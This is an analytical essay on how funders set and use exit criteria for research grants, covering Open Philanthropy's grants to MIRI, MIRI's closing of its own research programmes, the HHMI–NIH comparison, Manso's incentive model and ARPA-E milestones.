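Open Philanthropy made its next grant in February 2019, a few months after the date of the promised reassessment. The two-year grant came to $2,652,500 after an addition that November. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* gives the funder's view of MIRI in half a sentence, which says that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups. This is the closest thing to a two-year reassessment in Open Philanthropy's public accounts of the grants, though its staff may have carried out a fuller one privately. In its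 published reasons, Open Philanthropy did not say whether MIRI had met any of the three conditions, or whether anyone had asked.

A small committee of staff and trusted outside advisers had set the amount. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, the members read and discussed material from several grantees. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among them, with the option of saving some for later, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. Open Philanthropy tried this because it found it hard to choose the right size of grant for these organisations and thought it was giving them less oversight than it should, considering how much of their money it supplied. It also warned other donors that its investigations had been less deep than some of them seemed to believe.

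Averaging the amounts that committee members propose is a poor way to decide whether to stop funding a grantee. If four members of a five-person committee would give nothing and the fifth would give $10 million, the grantee receives $2 million. Taken literally, the procedure ends support only if every member votes for zero, which few committees will do. The funder chose averaging over majority or consensus to leave room for individual judgment. That makes sense for a funder looking for rare successes, because one member may see something the others have missed. But a committee could first vote on whether the grantee still meets its conditions, and then use the average to set the amount.

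In February 2020 Open Philanthropy followed the same procedure and made its largest grant to MIRI, $7,703,750 over two years. It repeated its sentence about the pros and cons almost word for word. This grant and the second half of the 2019 grant together came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of MIRI's expected budgets for 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2020). That annual sum was almost three times the one Open Philanthropy had considered too generous in 2016.

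| Award | Amount | Term | How the funder settled the amount | Conditions published for renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff judgment after the technical review | Three, joined by "and/or" |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Aim of paying about half of MIRI's budget | None |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of committee votes | None |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of committee votes | None |

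The four grants total about $14.6 million. As they grew, the published reasoning for them shrank from a long essay with conditions to a few lines with none. The grants also became harder to end. In 2016 MIRI could have replaced a quarter of its budget from reserves and other donors. If the funder had withdrawn 60% of the budget in 2020, MIRI would have had to draw heavily on its reserves or shrink, so a programme officer with doubts would have had more reason to keep quiet about them. A funder that expects to provide a growing share of a group's budget should therefore tighten its conditions as it gives more.

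### The case for loose conditions

Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, had defended this kind of funding in the organisation's April 2016 essay on hits-based giving. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90% likely to fail, and he judged rules for giving by whether they would have blocked philanthropy's greatest successes. He cited Katharine McCormick, who by one historian's account was the only funder of the crucial early research behind the contraceptive pill, and the Rockefeller Foundation, whose work on crop yields helped start the Green Revolution. He thought most such successes began without strong evidence that they would work. He granted that history books may have left out the failures, but thought few people would have been on a list of comparably prominent donors.

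Karnofsky argued that philanthropists can do this better than governments or companies because they do not need to make a profit or justify themselves to a wide public. He thought they should use that freedom to support ideas that take a great deal of knowledge to appreciate. They will therefore often be unable to defend a grant convincingly in writing, and he feared that staff who tried would drift towards grants that were easy to explain. A precise renewal condition has some of the same effect, because an officer who must show in two years that a grant met its conditions will prefer work that can meet them.

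MIRI's history gives this argument some support. A stricter funder might have renewed the grant only if most outside reviewers thought the results were important. In 2016 MIRI described the reviews as "generally negative" and accepted many of the criticisms as reasonable. But it said that two papers the reviewers thought unimportant had led directly to logical induction. If so, the reviewers were wrong about how promising the work was, and a funder that followed the majority would have stopped funding MIRI just as the agenda produced its best-received result. The episode suggests that a majority of reviewers can miss a promising line of work. It does not prove that the grant mattered, because MIRI already had the result and at least $2.4 million in reserve, and would probably have written it up anyway.

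Karnofsky had also written that it was a bad sign if no expert at all shared the funder's view, but that where experts disagreed, a funder had to be willing to side with particular ones. The 2017 renewal looks much less arbitrary in light of this reasoning. The funder had worried that no outstanding machine learning researcher seemed excited by MIRI's mathematics, and then it found one who was. It could remain sceptical, as most of its advisers did, and still believe that the small chance of a very large benefit had become more credible.

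The arrangement also suited MIRI. An employee, speaking personally in an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, wrote that MIRI wants to try many unusual things that each have a small chance of working, without having to justify each one exhaustively. The employee added that donors who want to buy a specific product should send less of their money to MIRI. The employee also called the agent foundations work a "slam dunk" and a large research effort of 2020 and 2021 absolutely the right bet, although that effort produced essentially nothing. Both judgments may be correct, but anybody can call a failed long shot a good bet. A reader in the same discussion asked how MIRI could tell which of its projects had succeeded and whether their goals had been worth pursuing.

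A funder can also set limits for a whole programme instead of for single grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes a "50/40/10 rule" for programme officers. Senior staff must understand and agree with the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For another 40%, they need only be able to imagine agreeing if they knew more. The last 10% is at the officer's discretion, subject to basic checks. An officer can therefore back a few agendas that nobody else understands. The rule limits how much money goes to speculative work, but it doesn't help the officer decide which speculative grants to end.

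### The objection that they bind nobody

A critic can accept the argument for funding long shots and still object to the terms of the 2016 grant. Karnofsky argued against requiring strong evidence of success before a grant, but a funder can follow that advice and still say beforehand what results would disappoint it. A funder that expects 90% of its projects to fail has more reason to describe failure in advance, because most of its grants will end that way.

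His essay even gives a reason for firm conditions. He wrote that staff had many friends in the effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and that it was sometimes hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it. This greatly raised the risk that staff would not judge objectively. The funder regarded MIRI as part of the same movement and counted its shared values in its favour. Karnofsky's remedies were to disclose such ties, look hard for counterarguments and consult colleagues without them. These are sensible, but a group of well-informed friends can follow all of them and still persuade themselves to fund another year. A written condition helps because people agree to it before they know whether they will want to keep it.

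The claim that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable has the same weakness. The funder gave no number, so no one could later say that the chance had fallen too low to justify another year of funding. "Nontrivial" could mean one in ten or, if the benefit were large enough, one in a thousand. Even a very rough estimate in 2017 would have given the funder something to revise in 2019 and 2020.

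Open Philanthropy could also have turned its actual reason for the 2017 renewal into a condition. It knew it would be persuaded by a reviewer who was interested in safety and whom both its own advisers and the wider field considered outstanding. In 2016 it could have chosen four such researchers and said it would stop funding MIRI after two years unless at least one of them thought the agenda had a good chance of mattering. This condition would not have required consensus or restricted MIRI's choice of problems. MIRI might well have met it. Other donors would then have learned more than they did from the actual renewal, because they would have known that Open Philanthropy had not kept searching until it found a favorable reviewer.

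Judging a funder on its whole record, as a defender might suggest, cannot replace exit criteria for single grants to theory agendas. No funder will make enough of these grants in time to learn from the results. If every grant really has a 10% chance of success, a funder has a 35% chance of seeing no success in its first ten. The chance of seeing only failures does not fall below 5% until the 29th grant. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (Wildeford, 2016) proposed a study to measure funders' overall records and offered $1,500 to whoever carried it out.

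### How the support ended, and exits elsewhere

Open Philanthropy's support seems to have lapsed, and the funder never publicly invoked the 2016 conditions to end it. The last grant was due to run out in about early 2022, and the funder discontinued its committee that February. MIRI had begun to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, by its own decision. MIRI (2024) explained that it did not need to raise money for some time because it was spending less than planned and had received major gifts in 2020 and 2021. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives Open Philanthropy's total as over $14.7 million as of July 2022, which matches the sum of the four grants and a separate $150,000 for a retraining project.

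In early 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had also funded the earlier grants, gave MIRI $10 million. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports the gift and names him, not Coefficient Giving, as the donor. By then MIRI mainly worked to inform the public and policymakers about the danger of advanced AI.

Open Philanthropy ended its support for some other groups more formally, with exit grants. In April 2016 it had given Future of Research $300,000 over two years. Good Ventures' *Future of Research — Exit Grant* dates the last payment, of $150,000, to July 2017, nine months before the first grant was due to run out. This was a year's funding at the earlier rate, so if the group kept spending at that rate, it had until about the spring of 2019 to find another donor. Open Philanthropy later made a $582,000 exit grant to FABRIC, which it had supported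 under its programme for building up work on global catastrophic risks. That grant was also meant to cover about a year.

Open Philanthropy stopped funding Future of Research partly because it doubted that it could judge the group's work. Three months later it gave MIRI $3.75 million, although it had found MIRI's research especially difficult to evaluate too. The favourable review explains some of the difference. But Open Philanthropy also regarded the risks of advanced AI as an outstanding cause with few people working on it, whereas its interests had moved away from science policy. It isn't clear that any result from Future of Research would have prevented that shift. MIRI also risked losing its funding if Open Philanthropy's interests changed, and Open Philanthropy could have protected it in 2016 by promising a year's funding if the funder ever left the field.

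## How MIRI ended its own research programmes

In 2020 MIRI scaled back a set of research projects it had begun in 2017, and in 2024 it closed its agent foundations programme and parted with the team. Its largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had given it grants for general support, so MIRI did not need the funder's agreement for either decision.

### A programme with a hiring target

By April 2017, MIRI's senior staff thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might well arrive sooner than they had expected. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* cited the field's growing funding and excitement as one reason. That December, in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*, MIRI said it was exploring new research directions alongside agent foundations and wanted software engineers to try out some of its ideas in code. It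 aimed to hire about ten research staff in two years and expected its budget to grow from roughly $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019. It also told donors how much growth each of three fundraising targets would pay for.

MIRI published no such target for the research itself. In a footnote, it warned that most experiments fail and said it wanted to "avoid setting expectations of immediate success". Two years later it had hired eight people and a ninth was about to start. Donors could see from this that MIRI was growing roughly as planned, but not whether the new researchers were making progress.

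In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), who ran MIRI, described the new directions in general terms. Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers inside a network little by little to reduce its errors, and can produce a very capable system whose inner workings nobody understands. MIRI hoped to find another general method of optimisation, designed from the start so that people could understand and direct the systems built with it. The ideas came from Soares, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun an earlier version of the work around 2015. Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon".

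MIRI's goal was what it calls deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Soares gave the example of infinity, about which even the best mathematicians had muddled ideas in 1700. Students today can learn the concepts that Georg Cantor and others later worked out. Progress of this kind is hard to demonstrate, and Soares conceded that for the time being people would have to judge it mostly by abstract argument. He also wrote that MIRI had long-term models of "what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". A funder would need those feats to set milestones, but Soares did not list them or say when MIRI expected to achieve them.

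### Keeping the results private

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results to itself unless it specifically decided to release them. One reason was that a better theory of optimisation might also help other people build more powerful AI. Soares did not know whether MIRI's ideas would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory, and thought it might take years to find out. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation without making the calculation any faster, so its inventor could safely publish it. Probability theory cannot sort photographs by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning methods that can.

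He also expected privacy to speed up the work. Some researchers had noticed that they avoided whole areas of thought when they might have to share the results, and said they thought more freely at closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and he doubted that it helped them much.

Soares also listed drawbacks, including that prospective donors would find it harder to know "whether our work is worth supporting". He expected MIRI to face this problem more or less in full, but thought it could now accept that, partly because money had become less scarce. Open Philanthropy increased its annual support over the next two years, so the policy evidently did not deter MIRI's largest donor.

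Even a well-chosen milestone is hard to use when the research is private. Soares said he had solved the original version of the tiling agents problem, part of the agent foundations agenda. The problem concerns when an AI that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. He said a paper on the result would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." A funder that had made solving this problem a milestone could not have told from his post whether MIRI had met it.

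### The decision of 2020

For the next two years, outsiders could learn little about the research except from MIRI's own summaries. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) reported in May that research had "continued apace". In December 2019 MIRI reported "steady progress" on the new directions but disappointment with the concrete results. A year later, in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the part of the work he had been most excited about had "largely failed" after nearly four years. He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

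Soares did not know why the work had failed. MIRI might have done it badly, the problem might be too hard, or the underlying theory might be wrong. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory. But he thought AGI might come soon enough that researchers should give up work that was going too slowly and look for something with a real chance of being ready in time. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the projects, and others turned to different experiments.

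MIRI connected the decision to the pandemic, when many of its researchers had moved to the countryside and lived and worked in small groups. They felt that this helped them get feedback faster, test their main doubts more often and change course more. MIRI called the move away from the 2017 directions the biggest of these changes. It did not attribute the decision to a scheduled review, but if the new arrangements prompted it, a review date set in 2017 might have done so sooner.

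### Agent foundations and the change of strategy

MIRI (2024) announced in January that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It now thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time. But governments and the public had taken the risk of extinction more seriously since the release of ChatGPT than MIRI had expected, so it would push for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength over the medium to long term and should remain a substantial focus.

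The announcement also said that MIRI would continue its alignment research and expand the research team. *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) repeated that MIRI was still supporting technical research programmes. In June, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Agent foundations had become MIRI's main focus in 2013, and a team had kept working on it after the leadership turned to the new directions in 2017.

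Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team and sponsored it inside MIRI, had grown increasingly pessimistic that such work would produce significant results in time. Senior leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella. They decided against both, and said only that parting ways "made the most sense".

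This decision depended much more on forecasts about AI than on the quality of the mathematics, which MIRI praised. As a rough illustration, suppose a sound agenda needs 20 years on average to produce its breakthrough, and that the breakthrough and AGI each have a constant chance of arriving in any year. If the median forecast for AGI is 30 years, there is a 68% chance that the breakthrough comes first. If the median is 9 years, the chance is 39%. The shorter forecast reduces the agenda's value by more than two-fifths, even if everyone's view of the mathematics stays the same.

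A poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023 produced a median forecast of nine years. MIRI could have based an exit criterion on this median by saying years earlier that it would close the programme if the median fell below, say, ten years. Without a rule like this, a shorter forecast can justify very different decisions. Shorter forecasts were part of why MIRI started new research in 2017 and, in 2024, parted with the people doing the old research.

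The research could continue after MIRI stopped paying for it. One reader of *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) thought the team might raise money more easily once it was separate from MIRI's political advocacy. Another funder who disagreed with MIRI's forecasts could also take over the work, since much of it was public.

MIRI remained financially healthy after the change. At the end of 2024, it was unsure whether donors to its alignment research would fund advocacy. Its fundraiser a year later raised $3.4 million of the $6 million target, including matching funds, and returning donors gave 62% of the direct donations. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million. With these gifts and the $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, MIRI had roughly tripled its reserves by June 2026. It still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research at the end of 2025.

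### Why free money may make stopping easier

Suppose a funder pays a team for three years to pursue one idea, and after 20 months the team realises that the idea will not work. If the team says so, it may lose 16 months of salaries, so it has a strong reason to try one more variation. With general support, the team can admit the failure and spend the remaining time on something better. The funder gives up control over the project but is more likely to be told honestly how it is going.

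The 2020 announcement fits this argument well. MIRI had received more than $6 million that year, most of it from Open Philanthropy, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had just awarded it another $563,000. Open Philanthropy's latest grant had more than a year to run. MIRI could therefore be blunter in a report to donors than most researchers are, and call its main research effort a failure, without risking the next year's salaries.

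General support does not remove all the pressure, because a recipient still wants the next grant. MIRI reported "steady progress" in December 2019, while it was trying to raise $1 million, and reported failure in December 2020, when it held no formal fundraiser. This is only weak evidence that fundraising made MIRI more optimistic, because MIRI also admitted in 2019 that it was disappointed with the concrete results, and it skipped the 2020 fundraiser partly because its plans were unsettled.

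The protection also covers the organisation better than its staff. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the agent foundations team and that he had been out of a job for just over a month. He had lost much of his research time in the first half of the year to taking part in the decision and later to applying for grants and jobs. Individual researchers are often the first to see that an idea is failing. If they expect to lose their jobs for saying so, they have the same reason to keep quiet as a team with a project grant, but they hide the bad news from their managers rather than from a funder. MIRI could have reduced this problem by promising each researcher a year's salary if it closed their programme.

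Soares and Yudkowsky also had an unusually strong reason to stop. They believed that AGI would arrive before slow research could be useful, and that everyone might die as a result. Leaders who feel no such urgency could use general support to continue a comfortable programme indefinitely.

### What nobody outside could check

The case for unrestricted funding is strongest if it leads people to report failure early, but MIRI's secrecy makes it impossible to judge whether that happened here. Four years may have been a reasonable trial of the 2017 directions, or the signs of failure may have been clear after two and the leaders may have needed another two to accept them. To tell which, an outsider would have to know what the researchers had tried and what they had expected to happen. Only MIRI, which also decided when to stop, had that information.

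Keeping the work private also limited what others could learn from its failure. Soares could not say whether the theory or MIRI's execution was at fault. Other researchers cannot investigate without the technical details, so another group could spend four years on the same idea.

Demski suspected that secrecy had slowed the work significantly by depriving it of the feedback that public research gets, although some people at MIRI disagreed. In 2018 Soares had predicted that secrecy would speed the work up. The 2017 research directions did move too slowly for their leaders, but there is no similar public programme to compare them with.

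The problem Soares had foreseen for donors came up again during *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that withholding most of the work might be reasonable when MIRI approached large private donors, but was a poor way to raise money from the public. For projects too dangerous to describe, the reader asked MIRI to list the hours spent, the general type of project, whether it was still going and any effects MIRI could point to. Such a list would show a funder where its money had gone, but not whether the research was any good.

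The MIRI employee who defended its long shots in that discussion replied that people somewhat overestimated how much MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI, and that this fear was not why it published no complete list of outputs and budgets. The employee also wrote that when people at MIRI estimate a project's chance of working out, they seem to be "pretty calibrated". If so, about two in ten of the projects they give a 20% chance would succeed, and donors would have good reason to trust MIRI's private judgment. But donors can only check this if someone has recorded the forecasts and the results.

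MIRI could have committed to forecasts without making its research public. In 2018 it could have listed the results it expected to achieve by the end of 2020, with a probability for each, and left the list with a person it trusted. That person could have opened it on the agreed date, asked MIRI for evidence and told donors only how many of the forecasts had come true. A funder could then have made its next grant depend on that number. MIRI had already explained logical induction to two of Open Philanthropy's people in confidence, so it could share unpublished work with a funder when it wanted to. Writing the list would have taken some research time, and the person holding it would have needed to check at the start that the results were not too easy to achieve.

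## Long grants with a lenient first review: HHMI compared with NIH

MIRI is a single organisation, and outsiders cannot check most of what it has reported about its failed research. American biomedicine allows a larger comparison. Some leading biologists hold long, flexible appointments from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), while others with similar records depend on shorter project grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of biomedical research. Three economists found that the HHMI group later published many more of the most-cited papers, and their study is the best-known evidence for long grants that tolerate early failure. HHMI also ends many appointments, under rules that a foundation could adapt.

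### Why forgive an early failure?

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) focuses on the researcher's choice of idea, which the earlier stopping models leave out. In its model, a person works for two periods and in each can idle, use a familiar method or try a new one. The new method is less likely to succeed at first, but a success would show that it is the better method.

Suppose the familiar method succeeds half the time. The new method has an even chance of being good, in which case it succeeds 80% of the time. Otherwise it never works. A researcher who uses the familiar method twice can expect 1.00 successes. One who starts with the new method, keeps it after a success and drops it after a failure can expect 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 1.02. Trying the new method first is slightly better, even though the first attempt will probably fail.

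If the funder ends the grant after a failure in the first period, the cautious plan yields 0.75 expected successes and the exploratory plan 0.72, so a researcher who wants as many successes as possible will choose the cautious plan.

In Manso's model, the best contract for encouraging exploration pays nothing for a success in the first period, because the familiar method is more likely to produce one than the new method is. It rewards two successes in a row, and it pays for a success that follows a failure so that the person keeps working after failing. Someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. If the new method is risky enough, the contract may reward the first failure, because failing is then the clearest sign that the person tried something new.

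The funder also has to commit to the whole arrangement at the start, because a series of short contracts costs more and sometimes cannot get the researcher to explore at all. The researcher needs to learn how the first attempt went. Otherwise, the researcher in the example would have to use one method throughout, and the new method would yield only 0.80 successes, compared with 1.00 for the familiar one.

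Manso still sees a use for stopping grants, because the threat of termination discourages idling, although it also encourages safe work. If idling is the bigger danger, the funder should threaten to dismiss people more readily than it would otherwise want to, but if safe work is the bigger danger, it should commit to keeping some people it would later prefer to drop. Theorists who care about a problem probably won't idle much, but they may well be tempted to prove lemmas that they can finish before the next review.

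### A lemonade stand with five pay schemes

Ederer and Manso tested these ideas with 379 participants in a laboratory at Harvard Business School (*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, 2013). Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, the price, and the lemonade's colour, sugar and lemon content. A letter from the previous manager recommended a decent recipe for the business district and said that the manager had never tried selling anywhere else. The school was the best location, but the old recipe did badly there. A participant who moved had to change at least two other things substantially to match the old profit.

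The experimenters assigned participants at random to different pay schemes. The amounts were in francs, worth one US cent each.

| Pay scheme | Participants | Share of rounds 1–10 outside the business district | Share at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage of 50 francs a round | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of profits from rounds 11–20 only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
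| The same, but dismissal after round 10 if profits so far are below 800 francs | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with 250 francs on dismissal | 78 | 59% | 65% |

Participants did best when they were paid for later profits and not penalized for early losses. This group also worked harder in the unpaid first half than those on a fixed wage, who explored less systematically and kept poorer records. A long grant with no review resembles the fixed wage, so the comparison supports both a lenient early review and a later one that affects funding.

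The threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit. But Ederer and Manso set the 800-franc threshold so that a participant could reach it without leaving the business district, and they note that their prediction depended on this. A funder should therefore ask whether low-risk work could meet its go/no-go milestone. If the foundation in the hypothetical logical induction grant demanded two published papers by month 18, the mathematicians could comply by writing about something easier. The milestone it chose, a proof in either direction about a listed class of statements, is harder to meet that way.

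The evidence for the payment on dismissal is weaker. The 45% and 65% in the table exclude people the experimenters had dismissed. When the experimenters judged everyone by their location at the end of round 10, the payment's advantage could have been due to chance. The payment increased the time people spent outside the business district in the first ten rounds, but this result was only just statistically significant by the usual test.

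*Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025) is a registered repeat of the experiment with at least 379 people in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

### Seventy-three investigators and their matches

In 1980 the biologist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Its reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. The NIH gave him the grant, but he put almost all his effort into the third project. It worked, the NIH renewed his grant in 1984, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize. Capecchi later wrote that his funding would have ended abruptly if he had not obtained strong data in time.

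*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) examined whether scientists take more gambles of this kind when their funder is more patient. Azoulay later co-wrote the 2018 defence of the ARPA model, so he has made a case for both approaches.

The typical NIH project grant lasted three to five years, and failure hurt the chances of renewal. Most HHMI investigators in the study had a first term of five years and could change projects at any time. Their first review was lenient and gave them detailed advice from eminent scientists. If HHMI did not renew them, they received two more years of funding.

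According to the study's working paper, first issued in 2009, the economists followed 73 investigators whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995. They had no list of the runners-up, so they compared these investigators with 393 biologists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. The prizes were small, and the winners still needed NIH grants. Juries had chosen both groups for their promise as scientists rather than for a particular project.

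Before appointment, the HHMI investigators had published an average of 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. To adjust for this difference, Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from earlier successful papers, NIH funding, career stage, sex and type of laboratory. They dropped 49 scientists who had no good counterpart in the other group, which left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners. They then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled HHMI investigators, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointment date.

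By this method, an HHMI appointment increased a scientist's total number of papers by 39%, papers in the top 5% by 55% and papers in the top 1% by 97%. The 97% figure is imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 23% to 215%, and a simpler before-and-after comparison without the weights gives 44%. Azoulay and colleagues found an increase with every method they tried, and with nearly all of them the increase was larger for the most-cited papers than for papers in general.

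HHMI's investigators also failed more often, as the argument for hits-based giving would predict. They published 35% more papers that ranked below their own least-cited earlier work, which is harder to explain if HHMI merely picked scientists who were about to become more successful. They also moved further from their earlier topics, and a wider range of journals cited them.

HHMI and NIH researchers published highly cited papers at about the same rate for the first three years after appointment. HHMI researchers published them at a clearly higher rate only after four or five years. A funder comparing the two groups' results at year 3 would have seen no reason to prefer HHMI's approach.

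### Money, prestige and selection

The matching corrects only for differences the economists could measure. HHMI's judges may have been good at spotting scientists who were about to branch out anyway. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule this out, although they note that the two groups' earlier papers were about equally novel and that similar juries had chosen both groups.

HHMI also gave its investigators a lot of money, and per dollar they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists did. Azoulay and colleagues reply that if truly creative ideas are scarce, papers per dollar is a poor measure of productivity. That may be right, but a foundation with a fixed budget still has to choose between one generous appointment and several ordinary grants, and the study does not show that the generous appointment produces more.

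Prestige seems to matter less. In related work, Azoulay and two other colleagues found that scientists' older papers attracted only modestly more citations after HHMI appointed them. But prestige can attract talented students. The 73 HHMI investigators trained 83 future winners of the early-career prizes, while the 393 scientists in the comparison group trained 90. Some of HHMI's advantage may therefore come from better students rather than patience.

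Since HHMI offered all its terms together, the study cannot show how much each one contributed. A foundation that copies the lenient review without the money, the advice or the freedom to change projects may get much less from it. Azoulay and colleagues also doubt that their results apply to less exceptional scientists, and say they did not intend the study to criticise the NIH. HHMI's reviews take up a lot of eminent scientists' time, so the quality of the reviews might fall if the programme grew much larger.

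### How HHMI stops

HHMI ended 15.5% of the appointments in the study after the first term and 28% of the remaining ones after the second, or about four in ten within two terms. In the second review, each extra paper in the top 1% was associated with a chance of renewal about five percentage points higher, but there was no such link in the first. Investigators believed that the first review panel mainly wanted to see whether they had taken on new projects with uncertain results. A panel can therefore be lenient about results and still check for something definite.

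For their reviews, HHMI investigators submitted their five most notable papers from the previous five years, although half had published 25 or more, and defended their work before an outside panel. A theory funder could similarly ask for a team's best two or three results, so that a long list of minor lemmas would not help.

HHMI later gave its newest investigators a first term of seven years instead of five, as Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter* reported in 2018. Each investigator in a more recent group will receive about $11 million over seven years, according to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *HHMI Names 26 New Investigators While Investing $300M in Their Work*. HHMI's scientific leaders decide on renewal after a panel assesses the work, according to UT Dallas' *Investigator Program*.

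The wind-down still lasts two years. HHMI's *Investigator Phase-out and Gift Options* guarantees full salary and an unchanged laboratory budget throughout, so that investigators can look for other funding and adjust their laboratories. Investigators who plan to continue their research at their host institution can end the appointment early, and HHMI may then give that institution most of the remaining money, up to $1.5 million, to support their work.

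HHMI also lets investigators who have passed at least two reviews request a final five years of funding instead of facing another review. The request is binding, and HHMI approves it only after looking at the investigator's work. Those who choose the review and fail it get the usual two years of funding.

This choice encourages people to act on what they privately know about their prospects. Suppose an investigator cares only about years of funding and expects HHMI to approve the request. Passing the review brings seven more years and probably the option of a five-year exit after that, for a total of twelve. Failing brings two. The review is then better than a guaranteed five years only if the chance of passing is above 30%. A foundation could offer theorists a similar choice on a smaller scale, such as a year's guaranteed salary if they close an agenda themselves and six months if a review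 closes it.

A wind-down is expensive if it funds more work on an agenda that has just failed its test. In the earlier stopping example, a 70/30 milestone at year 2 raised the grant's expected value from £1.4m to £2.2m. If the foundation had to fund two years of work after a failure, the expected value would fall to about £1.6m, losing three-quarters of what the milestone added. Funding one year would reduce it by about £0.3m instead of £0.6m. But if the promise of two years' notice led the team to choose an agenda with a 22% chance of being sound instead of 20%, the gain would offset the £0.6m loss.

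### From biologists to theorists

The evidence for patience comes from studies of biologists and lemonade sellers, who could find out whether a new approach was working. Capecchi could test whether his cells had taken up the altered gene at the right place. A safety theorist can check a proof, but no experiment will soon show whether the theorem matters for real AI systems. In Manso's model, exploration is worthwhile only because the person can abandon a new method after seeing it fail. If neither the theorist nor the funder can recognise failure, a longer grant may just mean more years on the same unsound agenda. The funder can partly make up for this by arranging serious criticism of the agenda's relevance during the grant, from people whose views will not affect funding before the second review.

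HHMI also starts with much stronger evidence about the people it funds, because it now requires candidates to have held their first independent faculty post for at least seven years. In the stopping example, raising the starting belief from 0.20 to 0.40 more than doubled the time a funder should wait, to 7.2 years. HHMI's seven-year terms might therefore make sense even if patience did not change how scientists behave. A foundation considering a young theorist with two papers has less reason to wait that long.

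HHMI also commits to a person, who may drop a failing project in the second year and spend the rest of the term on a better one. Its example is therefore little evidence for tying seven years of funding to a single agenda. A foundation that wants the benefits HHMI seems to get should let its theorists change direction and judge them later on the best of what they tried. It can still end support for a particular agenda, as MIRI did in 2020, while continuing to pay the people who worked on it.

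HHMI investigators keep an academic post at their host institution, and most can apply to the NIH if HHMI drops them. An independent theorist may have no other employer and few possible funders. Wind-down funding may therefore matter more in safety theory than in biology, though it would cost far less because it would cover only salaries, not a laboratory.

For the invented grant, the foundation could promise five years of funding, with a first review at month 24. The reviewers would ask whether the mathematicians had attempted the most uncertain part of the problem and could explain what they had learned, and would recommend stopping only if the answer was no. At month 54, different reviewers would ask for a theorem or an impossibility proof, and an argument that the result mattered. If either panel recommended stopping, the foundation would pay the team's salaries for a year after that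 decision. The foundation would lose the chance to stop at month 18 and save half the money if the team missed the original milestone.

The schedule also has to fit the time that may be left before AGI. A full HHMI term and wind-down last nine years, and in 2023 the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that AGI was nine years away. A foundation that shares their forecast cannot wait that long for a theory agenda to produce results, however well the schedule works for biologists.

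## Go/no-go milestones at DARPA and the record of ARPA-E

HHMI leaves its scientists alone for years and then asks a panel to judge them. At ARPA-E, the American agency for energy technology, an official checks every project quarterly and can change its targets, move its end date or recommend ending it. When Azoulay and colleagues described the ARPA model in 2018, they knew of only one quantitative analysis based on such an agency's internal records, and it used ARPA-E's.

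### From an idea to a set of milestones

An ARPA-type agency hires its programme managers from universities, companies or other parts of government, usually for three to five years. At ARPA-E, where the standard term is three years, a manager spends the first 12 to 18 months looking after predecessors' projects and designing a new programme. The manager looks for an important problem that others have neglected, talks to researchers and companies about it, and then pitches the programme to colleagues, who try to find its faults. A typical programme might give ten teams $3 million each.

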